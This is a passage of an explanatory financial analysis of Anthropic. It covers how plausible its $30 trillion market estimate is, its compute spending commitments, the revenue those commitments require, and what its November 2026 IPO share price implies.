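Nolan reports that Anthropic hopes for close to $200 billion in yearly sales by the end of the decade, while Reuters gave the date as 2028. Those sales would be only about two-thirds of 1% of the market estimate, but at the price and market share in the example, AI would have to do 22% of the work to produce them. If Reuters has the date right, that would have to happen within about two years. Acemoglu expected AI to affect only about 5% of all work within ten years. At a higher price, 30% of the wage cost, AI would need to do only about 7% of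 the work to reach the target.

Current spending gives some idea of the price. At $1,500 a month, a heavy user's Claude Code bill is $18,000 a year, perhaps a tenth of the full cost of employing an experienced American programmer. If Claude does half of that programmer's work, the price is about 20% of the wages it replaces. For an office worker who spends $75 a month, the bill is around 1% of a typical salary, but Claude may do very little of the job. Neither comparison shows what customers would pay for AI that did the whole job.

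The formula also works backward from Anthropic's current sales. At its third-quarter pace, the company would take in about $68 billion a year, which at the example's price and market share would mean that AI already does 7.5% of the work. That is hard to reconcile with surveys in which nine in ten firms report no effect on productivity or employment. The price of AI may be more than 10% of the wage cost, or Anthropic may have more than 30% of the market. Customers are probably also paying for work they would never have hired anyone to do, such as having Claude write a program five different ways and keeping the best version. This spending adds to Anthropic's revenue, but the formula doesn't count it because it starts from the value of existing work.

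### Who keeps the gain

Even if AI does a fifth of the world's knowledge work, the companies that supply it may keep only a little of its value. In Lu's example, a company used to pay $100 for a piece of work, and AI cuts the cost to $60. The company might keep $20 of the $40 saved as profit, while $5 might go to the cloud provider and $5 to a firm that adapts the model to a particular industry. Competition would lower prices for customers, which would use up some of the remaining $10, and the maker of the model would get what is left.

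Historical evidence supports this. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business kept about 2.2% of the value of new technology between 1948 and 2001. They captured only around 7% at first, and their extra profits then shrank by about a fifth each year as others copied them. Buyers got nearly all the rest through lower prices.

Nordhaus measured profit above a normal return, so multiplying his 2.2% by $30 trillion wouldn't predict revenue, but we can use it to check the example. If AI does $6 trillion of work a year, the gain is at most $6 trillion, and 2.2% of that is about $130 billion for all AI suppliers together. A company with 30% of sales would earn about $40 billion of that profit, or 22% of its $180 billion in revenue. That would be a very good business, but tiny beside a $30 trillion market. The 2.2% average includes many inventions anyone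 could copy, so a company whose product is hard to copy can keep more.

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of using AI to reach a given score on a test falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI work that costs $100 today would cost less than $8 in a year and about 60 cents in two. A supplier that kept selling the same abilities would soon have almost no revenue from them unless its customers bought vastly more.

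Anthropic deals with this by replacing its products quickly. According to Armstrong, models more than six months old bring in less than 20% of its revenue, and each new release cuts the cost of a task by 25% to 45%. After a 45% cut, customers have to buy 82% more tasks to keep revenue level. Armstrong compares Anthropic to a film studio because both depend on their next release, though a studio can keep earning from its old films.

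Rivals limit how long Anthropic can charge a high price for each new model. Armstrong writes that Anthropic's Fable model first faced real competition in the summer of 2026, from OpenAI and from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer for each use. A law firm can sort contracts without a model that can also prove theorems, and Brunicki expects more companies to adopt models built for their own industry on top of these cheaper systems.

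Some of Anthropic's sales probably helped create this competition. Fried reports that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules. According to Armstrong, most of them were AI laboratories distilling Claude, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Anthropic cut them off in August and September. By then it had received around $2 billion from these customers, and any that had distilled Claude still had the answers.

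The large cloud companies take a share as well. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They charge for these sales and also sell Anthropic the computing power behind Claude, so they can earn twice from the same customer. All three have invested in Anthropic and also compete with it.

AI companies could keep more of the value they create than past innovators did. Very few can afford to train a leading model, and those that can have little need to undercut each other while computing power is scarce. Damodaran separates mass-market AI, where the cheapest supplier should win, from premium AI that takes over highly paid work. He expects sellers of premium AI to have more power over prices, especially when they build a product around a customer's own data, which makes switching harder. Anthropic is plainly aiming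 for the premium market. But Damodaran warns that costs there are harder to cut if each more powerful model needs more computing, so sellers might not make high profits even at high prices.

The premium market also depends most on replacing people. Damodaran points out that AI would earn the most in the scenarios where many people lose well-paid jobs. He expects a political reaction, in which some countries could require employers to keep people in jobs that AI has made obsolete, or to keep paying those they lay off. An employer who had to pay for both the employee and the AI would save nothing, and would buy the AI only if it did the work better.

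### How investors treat the number

Brunicki defends the method but expects professional investors to treat the result more as a mission statement than as a literal estimate. To decide on a price, they will build their own forecasts from Anthropic's existing markets, its contracts and the products it plans to release soon, looking about five years ahead. The reported target of nearly $200 billion in sales matters far more to them than the $30 trillion. Brunicki thinks individual investors, who may never make their own forecasts, are more likely to take the headline figure at face value.

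Damodaran is harsher about the practice. He accepts that a market's size matters to the value of a business, but says that founders, venture capitalists and bankers have turned such estimates into a "gaming tool". Unlike Hickey, he does not conclude from this that AI is a bubble. He thinks AI is groundbreaking, but still wants to see how a company will turn the use of AI into profit.

In *Anthropic's $30 trillion fantasy* (Marcus, 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, warns that pension funds and individual investors are likely to be left with losses if the estimate proves unfounded. Pension funds employ professionals who can do the calculations Brunicki describes, but that doesn't always protect them, because many hold funds that track a stock index. Once Anthropic joins the index, those funds have to buy its shares, whatever their managers think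 of the estimate.

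## Whether the vision supports the spending commitments

Anthropic gives no date for reaching its market estimate, but its compute contracts have payment deadlines. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes its total, the latest available, from an amendment Anthropic filed on November 10. Of that total, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic could pay the first year's bill from cash it already has. To pay the 2028 to 2030 bills from revenue, it would need quarterly sales at least two and a half times those of the third quarter of 2026.

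### Why the published totals differ

The October filing did not include a total for Anthropic's spending commitments. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that Anthropic printed "more than $" and a blank in place of the figure. Journalists and analysts added up the contracts themselves and made different choices about what to include.

The count in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, is the easiest to follow. Contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX come to $389.9 billion, and deals with smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda raise that to $475 billion. Chip leases raise Kahn's total to as much as $750 billion. The figures add up if Kahn included $125.2 billion in leases and $150 billion, the top of Anthropic's own estimate, for Google chips due between 2028 and 2031.

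*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds the same $150 billion to $417 billion of compute deals and leaves out the leases. It describes the $417 billion as a deal that Anthropic signed on December 31, 2025. That amount is more likely the sum of deals signed after that date, because Amazon, Google and SpaceX all signed their large contracts in 2026.

The $441 billion in Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, is the non-cancelable 70% of seven contracts worth $630 billion. Kahn's cloud contracts and the chip leases add up to about the same if one uses Parekh's figure of $161 billion for the leases. That figure is higher than $125.2 billion, probably because it includes interest. Adding the future Google chips brings the October contracts to nearly $800 billion, the total that Parekh and Mowshowitz both give.

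| Total | Source | What it counts | Years | Room to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Draft prospectus, reported September 28 | Minimum spending with six partners | About ten, to 2036 | About 20% |
| $567 billion | Forlini, October 26 | Compute deals, plus the top estimate for future Google chips | Up to 20 | The estimate is not a fixed bill |
| $441 billion | Tully, October 27 | The firm part of seven contracts worth $630 billion | To 2036 | None, except for a supplier's breach |
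| About $800 billion | Parekh and Mowshowitz, October 28 | Cloud contracts, chip leases and the estimate | To 2036 | About 30% of the $630 billion, plus the estimate |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of November 2 | All signed purchases and leases, without the estimate | To 2045 | $213.8 billion is conditional or terminable |

The increase between October and November was larger than it looks. The $895.4 billion leaves out the estimate for future Google chips, so it should be compared with Tully's $630 billion, not $800 billion. Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud grew by only about $7 billion in that week. Most of the remaining $260 billion or so probably comes from contracts that the October counts missed, such as leases on data centers that have not opened, and from deals Anthropic signed during October. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts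 the payments that Anthropic estimates but leaves out of its total at $150 billion to $175 billion, which would bring the total to more than $1 trillion if Anthropic makes them.

### What Anthropic owes each supplier

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have the firmest contracts. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains that Anthropic promised to spend a minimum amount with each, regardless of how much it uses. If it buys less than the minimum from Amazon or Google, it has to pay the difference. It can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, though it can also drop any part of the Microsoft order that Microsoft fails to deliver. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that the three minimums average about $34 billion a year.

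| Supplier | Amount | Period | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Anthropic can drop undelivered capacity |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
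| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Notes can replace up to $42 billion of cash rent |
| Nscale, Lambda and others | About $85 billion | Varies | Partly conditional on the suppliers' financing and sites |

These contracts come to about $640 billion. The remaining $250 billion or so includes commitments to the chip maker AMD and leases on data centers. Anthropic also has a contract worth about $11.6 billion with Akamai, an internet infrastructure company. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found the contract in Akamai's filings and reports that Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai.

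The SpaceX contracts, which give Anthropic the use of Nvidia chips, are the largest it can cancel. Zinner reports that spending under them should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Either company can cancel the first contract after January 2027 and the second after March. SpaceX sells its own AI models, so it could take the capacity back when Anthropic needs it most.

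*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines the $213.8 billion of commitments that are conditional or that one side can end. Some depend on the supplier obtaining financing, a building or a permit. For example, if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on its site, $34.9 billion of its contract ends. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due by September 2027, so most of the SpaceX money must fall outside that total. Either Anthropic includes it among its firm commitments, or it counts only the part it cannot cancel.

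### The case for ordering years ahead

Anthropic bases its argument for these contracts on its vision of AI spreading through most of the economy. Many more people would then use Claude for many more tasks, and each use takes computing power. New data centers need land, electricity and chips, which take years to arrange, so a company that waits for customers before ordering won't have the computing power to serve them.

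Better models need more compute too. Anthropic writes, in a passage quoted by Forlini, that its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Most of the compute it buys may already go into building the next model. According to Kahn, serving paying customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while total compute and infrastructure costs were about $9 billion, based on Zinner's figures. Research, training and free use presumably account for most of the difference. A company without enough compute therefore risks losing customers this year and offering a worse model next year.

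The suppliers add to the pressure, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also need computing power for their own AI products. Anthropic warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". A long contract gives Anthropic a claim on capacity that a rival might otherwise take, but doesn't guarantee on-time delivery. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from others was running late.

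This year's events support the case for ordering early. The Information reported that demand for Claude Code and for Cowork, a similar tool for office work, surprised Anthropic. The company had to rent more computing capacity at short notice, which cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic says that capacity rented this way costs "significantly more" than the same capacity under a long contract, so ordering too little in 2025 raised its costs in 2026.

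Ordering too much capacity could do far more damage than ordering too little. According to EconoTimes, Dario Amodei said at the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. If it orders too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it. He said Anthropic therefore plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning growth so low that the company thinks it has only about a one-in-ten chance of doing worse.

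Economists call this kind of decision the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many will sell. If U is the profit lost on each unit the seller runs short, and O is the money wasted on each unit left over, the best order is large enough to meet demand with probability

q = U / (U + O)

Suppose $100 of sales requires $48 of compute and $33 of other costs, which is close to Anthropic's position in mid-2026. Having too little compute to make those sales then loses $19 of profit, and buying compute that goes unused wastes $48, so q is 19 / 67, or 28%. Anthropic should therefore plan for fairly weak demand and accept that it will often run out of compute. But if turning customers away also loses $100 of future profit because they don't come back, U is $119 and q rises to 71%.

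The disagreement about Anthropic's spending is largely about that future loss. Investors who think customers will switch freely between AI models should want Anthropic to order compute cautiously, while those who think a company short of compute falls behind for good should want it to order a lot. The formula ignores the risk of bankruptcy, which is a good reason to plan for less compute than the formula gives in either case, as Amodei said Anthropic does.

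### Revenue, losses and cash

Anthropic's revenue has quickly overtaken its compute spending. Parekh calculates that in the first quarter of 2025 the company spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. Over all of 2025 it spent $7.33 billion against nearly $4.6 billion in revenue, or about $1.60 per dollar. By the second quarter of 2026 the figure had fallen to $0.48, and Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters covered by the October filing.

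Zinner reports Anthropic's explanation that revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had already ordered. Because that cost is fixed, its share of revenue shrinks as sales grow but would rise if they fell.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute costs rose by 77%, to $9.9 billion, while revenue rose by 47%, to $17.0 billion, so compute costs equaled 58% of revenue. The company made an operating loss of $567 million. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the $5.0 billion of short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching charitable donations. The donation charge used no cash, and without it the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

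The net losses are much larger, but they are a much weaker guide to how the business is performing. Anthropic had a net loss of $42 billion in 2025, and Wang reported that roughly $34 billion of this was an accounting charge on financing that could convert into shares. Companies book this kind of paper loss, called a fair-value charge, when such financing becomes more valuable.

Suppose a startup borrows $100 from an investor, who can take ten shares instead of repayment. When a share is worth $10, the loan is worth $100. If the startup does well and its shares rise to $30, the investor can claim shares worth $300. The startup then records a $300 debt and a $200 loss, although it has paid nobody and its business has improved. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears and the other owners hold a smaller part of a more valuable company.

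Anthropic's outstanding notes all belong to Amazon. Amazon lent $6.2 billion, according to Zinner, but because the notes can become shares, Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion at the end of September. Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion on the same day, which shows how much these figures depend on judgment. Mowshowitz treats the notes as already converted in practice. *Adding it Up* reports that the notes' rise in value produced $94.3 billion of charges in the first nine months of 2026. These charges reflect a real loss to shareholders, who have to share the company with Amazon, but they don't reduce the money available for compute.

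Anthropic has enough money to meet its commitments for now. It ended 2025 with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments. In the first half of 2026, it raised $110.8 billion through financing and generated $3.9 billion from operations. By the end of September it held $131.9 billion and could borrow another $14.8 billion, together about twice what it has to pay suppliers over the following year. Nearly all of this money came from investors, so it is better evidence of their confidence in the company than of what the company can earn.

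### How much revenue the commitments require

A rough test divides the yearly payments by the share of revenue that goes to compute. If Anthropic had to pay the $895.4 billion in equal parts over five years, it would owe $179 billion a year. At 48 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, it would need

$179 billion / 0.48 ≈ $373 billion a year

Anthropic would have to average $373 billion in revenue a year from the start, five and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Few companies have ever taken in $373 billion in a year.

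The actual schedule is much easier to meet. According to the November 10 figures, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the first year and then an average of $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. The table shows how much revenue it would need if it spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, as in the second quarter of 2026, or 58 cents, as in the third. The last column uses 67 cents, at which Anthropic would roughly break even, because its other costs in the third quarter, excluding the donation charge, were a third of revenue.

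| Period | Payments per year | Revenue at 48 cents | Revenue at 58 cents | Revenue at 67 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $71 billion | $147 billion | $122 billion | $106 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $117 billion | $244 billion | $202 billion | $175 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $30 billion | $62 billion | $52 billion | $45 billion |

The final row is low only because Anthropic has not yet signed most of the contracts it will need in the 2030s. The earlier rows are also minimums, since a growing company will buy more than it has promised to. Payments will probably rise between 2027 and 2030, so they should be somewhat easier to meet in 2028 than the average suggests, and harder in 2030.

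*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives two revenue projections for the first year, which Cape Fear later updated with the full third-quarter results. Quarterly revenue growth fell by about two-thirds in the third quarter, from 144% to 47%. Anthropic would take in $81.7 billion over the next four quarters if the growth rate kept falling by two-thirds each quarter, and $193.6 billion if it stayed at 47%. Anthropic needs $106 billion to break even, which would require growth of a little under 20% a quarter.

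Growth will probably stay above the lower projection. By Anthropic's measure, customers who were already paying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much as they did then. For the lower projection to come true, growth would have to almost stop within two quarters. Even then, the company could cover the first year's shortfall of about $16 billion from its cash.

The years after that are harder to judge. If Anthropic pays suppliers $117 billion in 2028, it needs $175 billion in revenue to break even, so it would lose money if it missed its projection of $190 billion to $200 billion by more than about 10%. That is a much smaller margin than Amodei's policy of planning for the 10th percentile would suggest. He described that policy before Anthropic signed most of these contracts, and they are consistent with it only if the company is counting on its cash, on being able to leave its SpaceX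 contract, or on its projection being cautious.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than the company has committed to pay its suppliers. Kahn reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay only for what they use. Contracts for future sales came to about $10.8 billion in June, less than a sixth of what Anthropic owes suppliers in the next year alone. The company has begun offering lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum. It tells investors that it has to "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments.

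Meeting the spending commitments doesn't require AI to change the economy more than electricity did. At the prices and market share in the previous section's example, revenue of $175 billion would mean that AI does about 19% of the work in Anthropic's $30 trillion estimate. That is a lot of work for 2028, but AI might do that much even if it became only as useful as the personal computer. Whether Anthropic can meet the commitments depends more on when customers start paying than on how much AI eventually changes the economy.

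### If growth comes two years late

A delay of two years would hardly show in a history of AI, but it would show in Anthropic's bank account.

In the first of two hypothetical cases, revenue is $120 billion in the year to September 2027 and rises by $60 billion a year after that. This path matches Anthropic's projection for 2028. In the second, late case, revenue stays at $68 billion a year for two years and then follows the same path. In both cases, compute payments follow the published schedule and other costs are a third of revenue.

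| Year to September | Compute payments | Revenue on time | Gain or loss | Revenue two years late | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $71 billion | $120 billion | +$9 billion | $68 billion | −$25 billion |
| 2028 | $117 billion | $180 billion | +$3 billion | $68 billion | −$72 billion |
| 2029 | $117 billion | $240 billion | +$43 billion | $120 billion | −$37 billion |
| 2030 | $117 billion | $300 billion | +$83 billion | $180 billion | +$3 billion |

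If growth comes on time, Anthropic roughly breaks even for two years and then makes a lot of money. If growth comes one year late, the company's total loss peaks at about $63 billion, which it could comfortably cover with the $146.7 billion in cash and credit it had at the end of September 2026. If growth comes two years late, the company uses up about $135 billion by September 2029, leaving only about $12 billion of that cash and credit.

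The share sale makes the late case much safer, since Tully expected it to lift Anthropic's reserves to well over $200 billion. But the table leaves out the future Google chips. If Anthropic also paid $150 billion for those in equal parts from 2028 to 2031, the late case would cost it about $235 billion by September 2030, which could exhaust the larger reserves. The late case also assumes that two years of flat sales do no lasting harm. A company in that position would have trouble keeping its researchers and its lead, and the growth might never come.

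### What could soften the blow

Ending its SpaceX contracts would help Anthropic most. It could give notice on both by March 2027 and be out by the end of May. At $3.1 billion a month, that would save about $85 billion by September 2029 and cut the loss in the late case from $135 billion to about $50 billion. The saving is this large only if the published schedule includes the SpaceX contracts in full. If Anthropic counted only the part it cannot cancel, the table already includes the saving.

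Anthropic has also left some later spending uncommitted. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips in data centers that other companies run for it. *Anthropic, Amended* explains that the company secures the buildings and power early but waits to order chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of the cost of a data center, so waiting to order them delays the commitment of most of the money.

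The conditional contracts are less useful than their size suggests, because Anthropic mostly can't choose when the conditions fail. Suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda have to borrow to build capacity. If lenders lose confidence in AI, some of that capacity will never arrive and Anthropic won't have to pay for it, which would help if Anthropic had too few customers. But lenders could also pull back while Claude's customers still want more. Anthropic warns that suppliers' financing problems could delay or reduce its capacity. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely shut out companies that depend on AI data centers, though this is weak evidence because he competes with those companies for customers.

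Some suppliers have agreed to lend Anthropic money. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the notes carry interest of 9% a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic paid $10 billion of rent this way and settled after five years, it would owe

$10 billion × (1 + 0.09 / 4)^20 ≈ $15.6 billion

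The rate rises to 13% for notes that Anthropic issues during what the agreement calls a breach period. The notes would get Anthropic through a bad year, but it would need even more revenue afterwards.

Google has offered up to $20 billion and Amazon up to $15 billion. Google can delay its payments if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so much of that money might not be available in the late case. Amazon pays in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity, so its money is more dependable if sales are slow but less dependable if construction is slow.

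Anthropic could also shift capacity from training to serving customers. Most of its compute apparently goes to research and training, so it could serve far more customers with the capacity it has already ordered. This would help if demand arrived late and then rose suddenly. It would not help if there were too few customers, because Anthropic would owe the same amount however it used the chips. Training less would also slow its work on better models.

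The largest suppliers would have good reasons to renegotiate. At the end of September, Amazon valued its notes and shares in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with it. Amazon would lose far more from Anthropic's collapse than from waiting for its money. *Adding it Up* calculates that Anthropic's contracts are worth between 1.5% and about 4% of yearly revenue at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. These companies could afford to wait, but Nscale could not, because its contract is worth about 23 times its revenue each year.

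Anthropic could raise money by selling more shares, as it has done so far. In the late case it would be selling after two years without growth, probably at a much lower price, so existing shareholders would give up more of the company for the same amount of cash.

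## What the share price assumes

Anthropic's November 2026 share sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. To give buyers a normal return, Anthropic would need yearly revenue of roughly $230 billion to $590 billion by 2030, depending mostly on how profitable it becomes. That would be enormous growth for one company, but it wouldn't require AI to change the economy as much as industrialization did.

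### From $965 billion to $1.5 trillion

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026) used a count of 16.94 billion shares, which puts the June price at about $59 a share.

By August, press reports were discussing twice that value. Cape Fear Advisors collected the reports, starting with one in the Financial Times that Anthropic could seek a valuation of at least $2 trillion. In mid-October, Reuters reported that people at an investor meeting had discussed about $1.5 trillion. It also reported that some were disappointed by the company's slowing growth, so a slower quarter apparently mattered more to them than Anthropic's account of the next fifty years.

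On November 10 Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Headlines that day put the company's value at figures from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, traced the range to different share counts. About 13.09 billion shares would exist after the sale, according to Singh in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* The "fully diluted" count, about 18 billion, also includes options, stock promised to employees and other securities that could become shares.

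The fully diluted count is better for judging the price. If Anthropic does well, most of the extra shares it includes will be issued, and their owners will have a claim on part of the profits. Using this count overstates the company's value a little, because option holders have to pay for their shares.

### The offering and the first two weeks of trading

Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to raise both the price and the number of shares. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reported a final price of $83 for 980 million shares. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million. Anthropic (2026) put the total at $93.5 billion, with $91.6 billion going to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. The IPO would have been the largest on record even without the extra shares.

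Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Several also supply Anthropic, so their willingness to pay $83 is weaker evidence of value than a pension fund's would be. Google also benefited because, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, its purchase of about $10 billion halved the $20 billion of financing that Anthropic could still request from it. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after costs, which would roughly double the cash and securities it held in September.

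Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 at $111.50, dropped to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) bases its $1.3 trillion figure on the smaller share count. At the same closing price, the fully diluted count gives a valuation of about $1.75 trillion.

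The shares fell below the offer price the following week, then recovered just as quickly. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that they rose about 16% on November 30. The shares reached another record after trading on December 3, according to the German report *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) (roughly, "IPO crash forgotten"). On December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price, at around $120, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

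| Date | Share price | Value on about 13.4 billion existing shares | Value on about 18 billion fully diluted shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, offer price | $83.00 | $1.11 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| November 19, opening | $111.50 | $1.49 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | $1.30 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| November 20, close | $88.91 | $1.19 trillion | $1.60 trillion |
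| Following week, low | $73.85 | $0.99 trillion | $1.33 trillion |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | $1.43 trillion | $1.92 trillion |
| December 4 | About $120 | $1.61 trillion | $2.17 trillion |

The count of existing shares is slightly higher here than Singh's because Anthropic enlarged the sale after November 10.

### How to read a price backwards

An analyst normally forecasts a company's profits and works out what its shares should cost. With a company as young as Anthropic, it is often more useful to start from the price and solve for the revenue that would justify it:

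R = V × (1 + k)^T / (m × P)

Here V is the company's value today, k is the yearly return a buyer requires, and T is the number of years. The profit margin, m, is the share of revenue left after all costs and taxes. P is the price-to-earnings ratio after T years, which is the company's value divided by its yearly profit. The formula assumes that Anthropic pays no dividends during those years.

A cautious buyer at the offer price might want a return of 12% a year and expect Anthropic to end up with a 20% profit margin and a price-to-earnings ratio of 20. Anthropic's value would then have to grow from $1.5 trillion to $2.36 trillion over the four years to the end of 2030. At 20 times earnings, that value requires an annual profit of $118 billion, which at a 20% margin requires revenue of $590 billion.

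A generous buyer might accept 8% a year and expect a 30% margin and a ratio of 30. The table applies both sets of assumptions to the offer price and to the December 4 price, counting four years to 2030 and nine to 2035. The growth rates start from Goldman Sachs's forecast of $52 billion in revenue for 2026.

| Share price and target year | Revenue needed, cautious | Yearly growth | Revenue needed, generous | Yearly growth |
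|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83, 2030 | $590 billion | 84% | $227 billion | 45% |
| $83, 2035 | $1.04 trillion | 39% | $333 billion | 23% |
| $120, 2030 | $854 billion | 101% | $328 billion | 58% |
| $120, 2035 | $1.50 trillion | 45% | $482 billion | 28% |

Walmart and Amazon, the world's two largest companies by revenue, each took in around $700 billion in 2025. A cautious buyer at the December price therefore needs Anthropic's revenue to exceed that of either company within four years.

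Anthropic reportedly projects $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. From there, it would have to grow by about 8% a year to satisfy the generous buyer at $83 by 2030, and by about 74% a year to satisfy the cautious one. The generous case is a little too easy, though, because investors would not normally pay 30 times earnings for a company growing at 8%. Anthropic would have to be growing much faster than that in 2030 to keep that ratio.

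The margin is hard to judge because Anthropic made an operating loss in its latest quarter. Its governance adds to the doubt, because ordinary shareholders would have little say if Anthropic put the public benefit first and held back a dangerous but profitable model. Anthropic's seven founders own a company that has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a trust chooses most of the directors.

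The formula also leaves out new shares. Technology companies pay their staff partly in stock, so each existing share slowly becomes a smaller part of the company. If the number of shares grew by 2% a year beyond those already in the fully diluted count, the revenue needed would be 8% higher in 2030 and about 20% higher in 2035.

### How published valuations compare

Estimates from analysts outside the sale are mostly close to the cautious column. In June, PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify a value of $965 billion. It required a 12% yearly return and assumed that Anthropic would turn 30% to 35% of its revenue into free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for equipment. It also assumed that this cash flow would grow by 3% a year forever after 2030, which makes the company worth only about 11 times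 its 2030 cash flow. On the same assumptions, the offer price requires revenue of $540 billion to $700 billion in 2030, and the December price requires about $780 billion to $1 trillion.

PitchBook also estimated what Anthropic was worth under different conditions. Its middle case was $550 billion to $875 billion, and its optimistic case was $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion. The offer price falls within the optimistic case, and the December price is well above that range. PitchBook made these estimates before the public filing, but the filing did not overturn them. PitchBook wanted Anthropic to keep 40% to 50% of revenue after paying for compute, and Anthropic kept 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third. PitchBook sells data and research to professional investors, so it benefits from interest in companies like Anthropic but has no obvious reason to want a particular price.

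Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation and has no apparent stake in the result, did a similar calculation in August for the rumored value of $2 trillion. Assuming an after-tax operating margin of 30% and a required return of 10% a year, he found that Anthropic would need about $1.2 trillion of revenue if the AI market took ten years to mature, or about $2 trillion if it took fifteen. A longer wait requires more revenue because the required return compounds each year. Scaled to the offer price, his ten-year figure is about $900 billion. He does not claim to know whether Anthropic is worth $2 trillion. He calls himself an AI novice and uses the free version of ChatGPT, which matters little for the arithmetic but more for judging how large the market could get.

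Goldman Sachs, a lead bank on the offering, was much more optimistic about revenue. It stood to earn fees from the sale, so it had a reason to encourage buyers. *高盛预计Anthropic 2030年营收超6000亿美元，五年增长逾130倍* (2026) (roughly, "Goldman expects Anthropic's 2030 revenue to exceed $600 billion"), a report on the Chinese site ifeng, describes a forecast Goldman presented to a potential investor. In the forecast, revenue rises from $52 billion in 2026 to $136 billion in 2027 and about $685 billion in 2030. Revenue on that scale would satisfy the cautious buyer at $83.

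Goldman expects Anthropic to make an operating profit of $65.2 billion in 2030, less than 10% of revenue, and free cash flow of $33.6 billion, in what would be its first full year of positive cash flow. If the company had to be worth $2.36 trillion by then, buyers would be paying 36 times its operating profit, before tax. Compute is one reason the margin is so thin. *高盛为Anthropic IPO强力背书* (roughly, "Goldman strongly endorses Anthropic's IPO"; Bao, 2026) reports that Goldman expects compute spending of nearly $400 billion a year by the end of the decade, or about 58 cents per dollar of revenue, the same as in the third quarter of 2026. So even Goldman, the bank selling the shares, expected most of the payoff to come after 2030.

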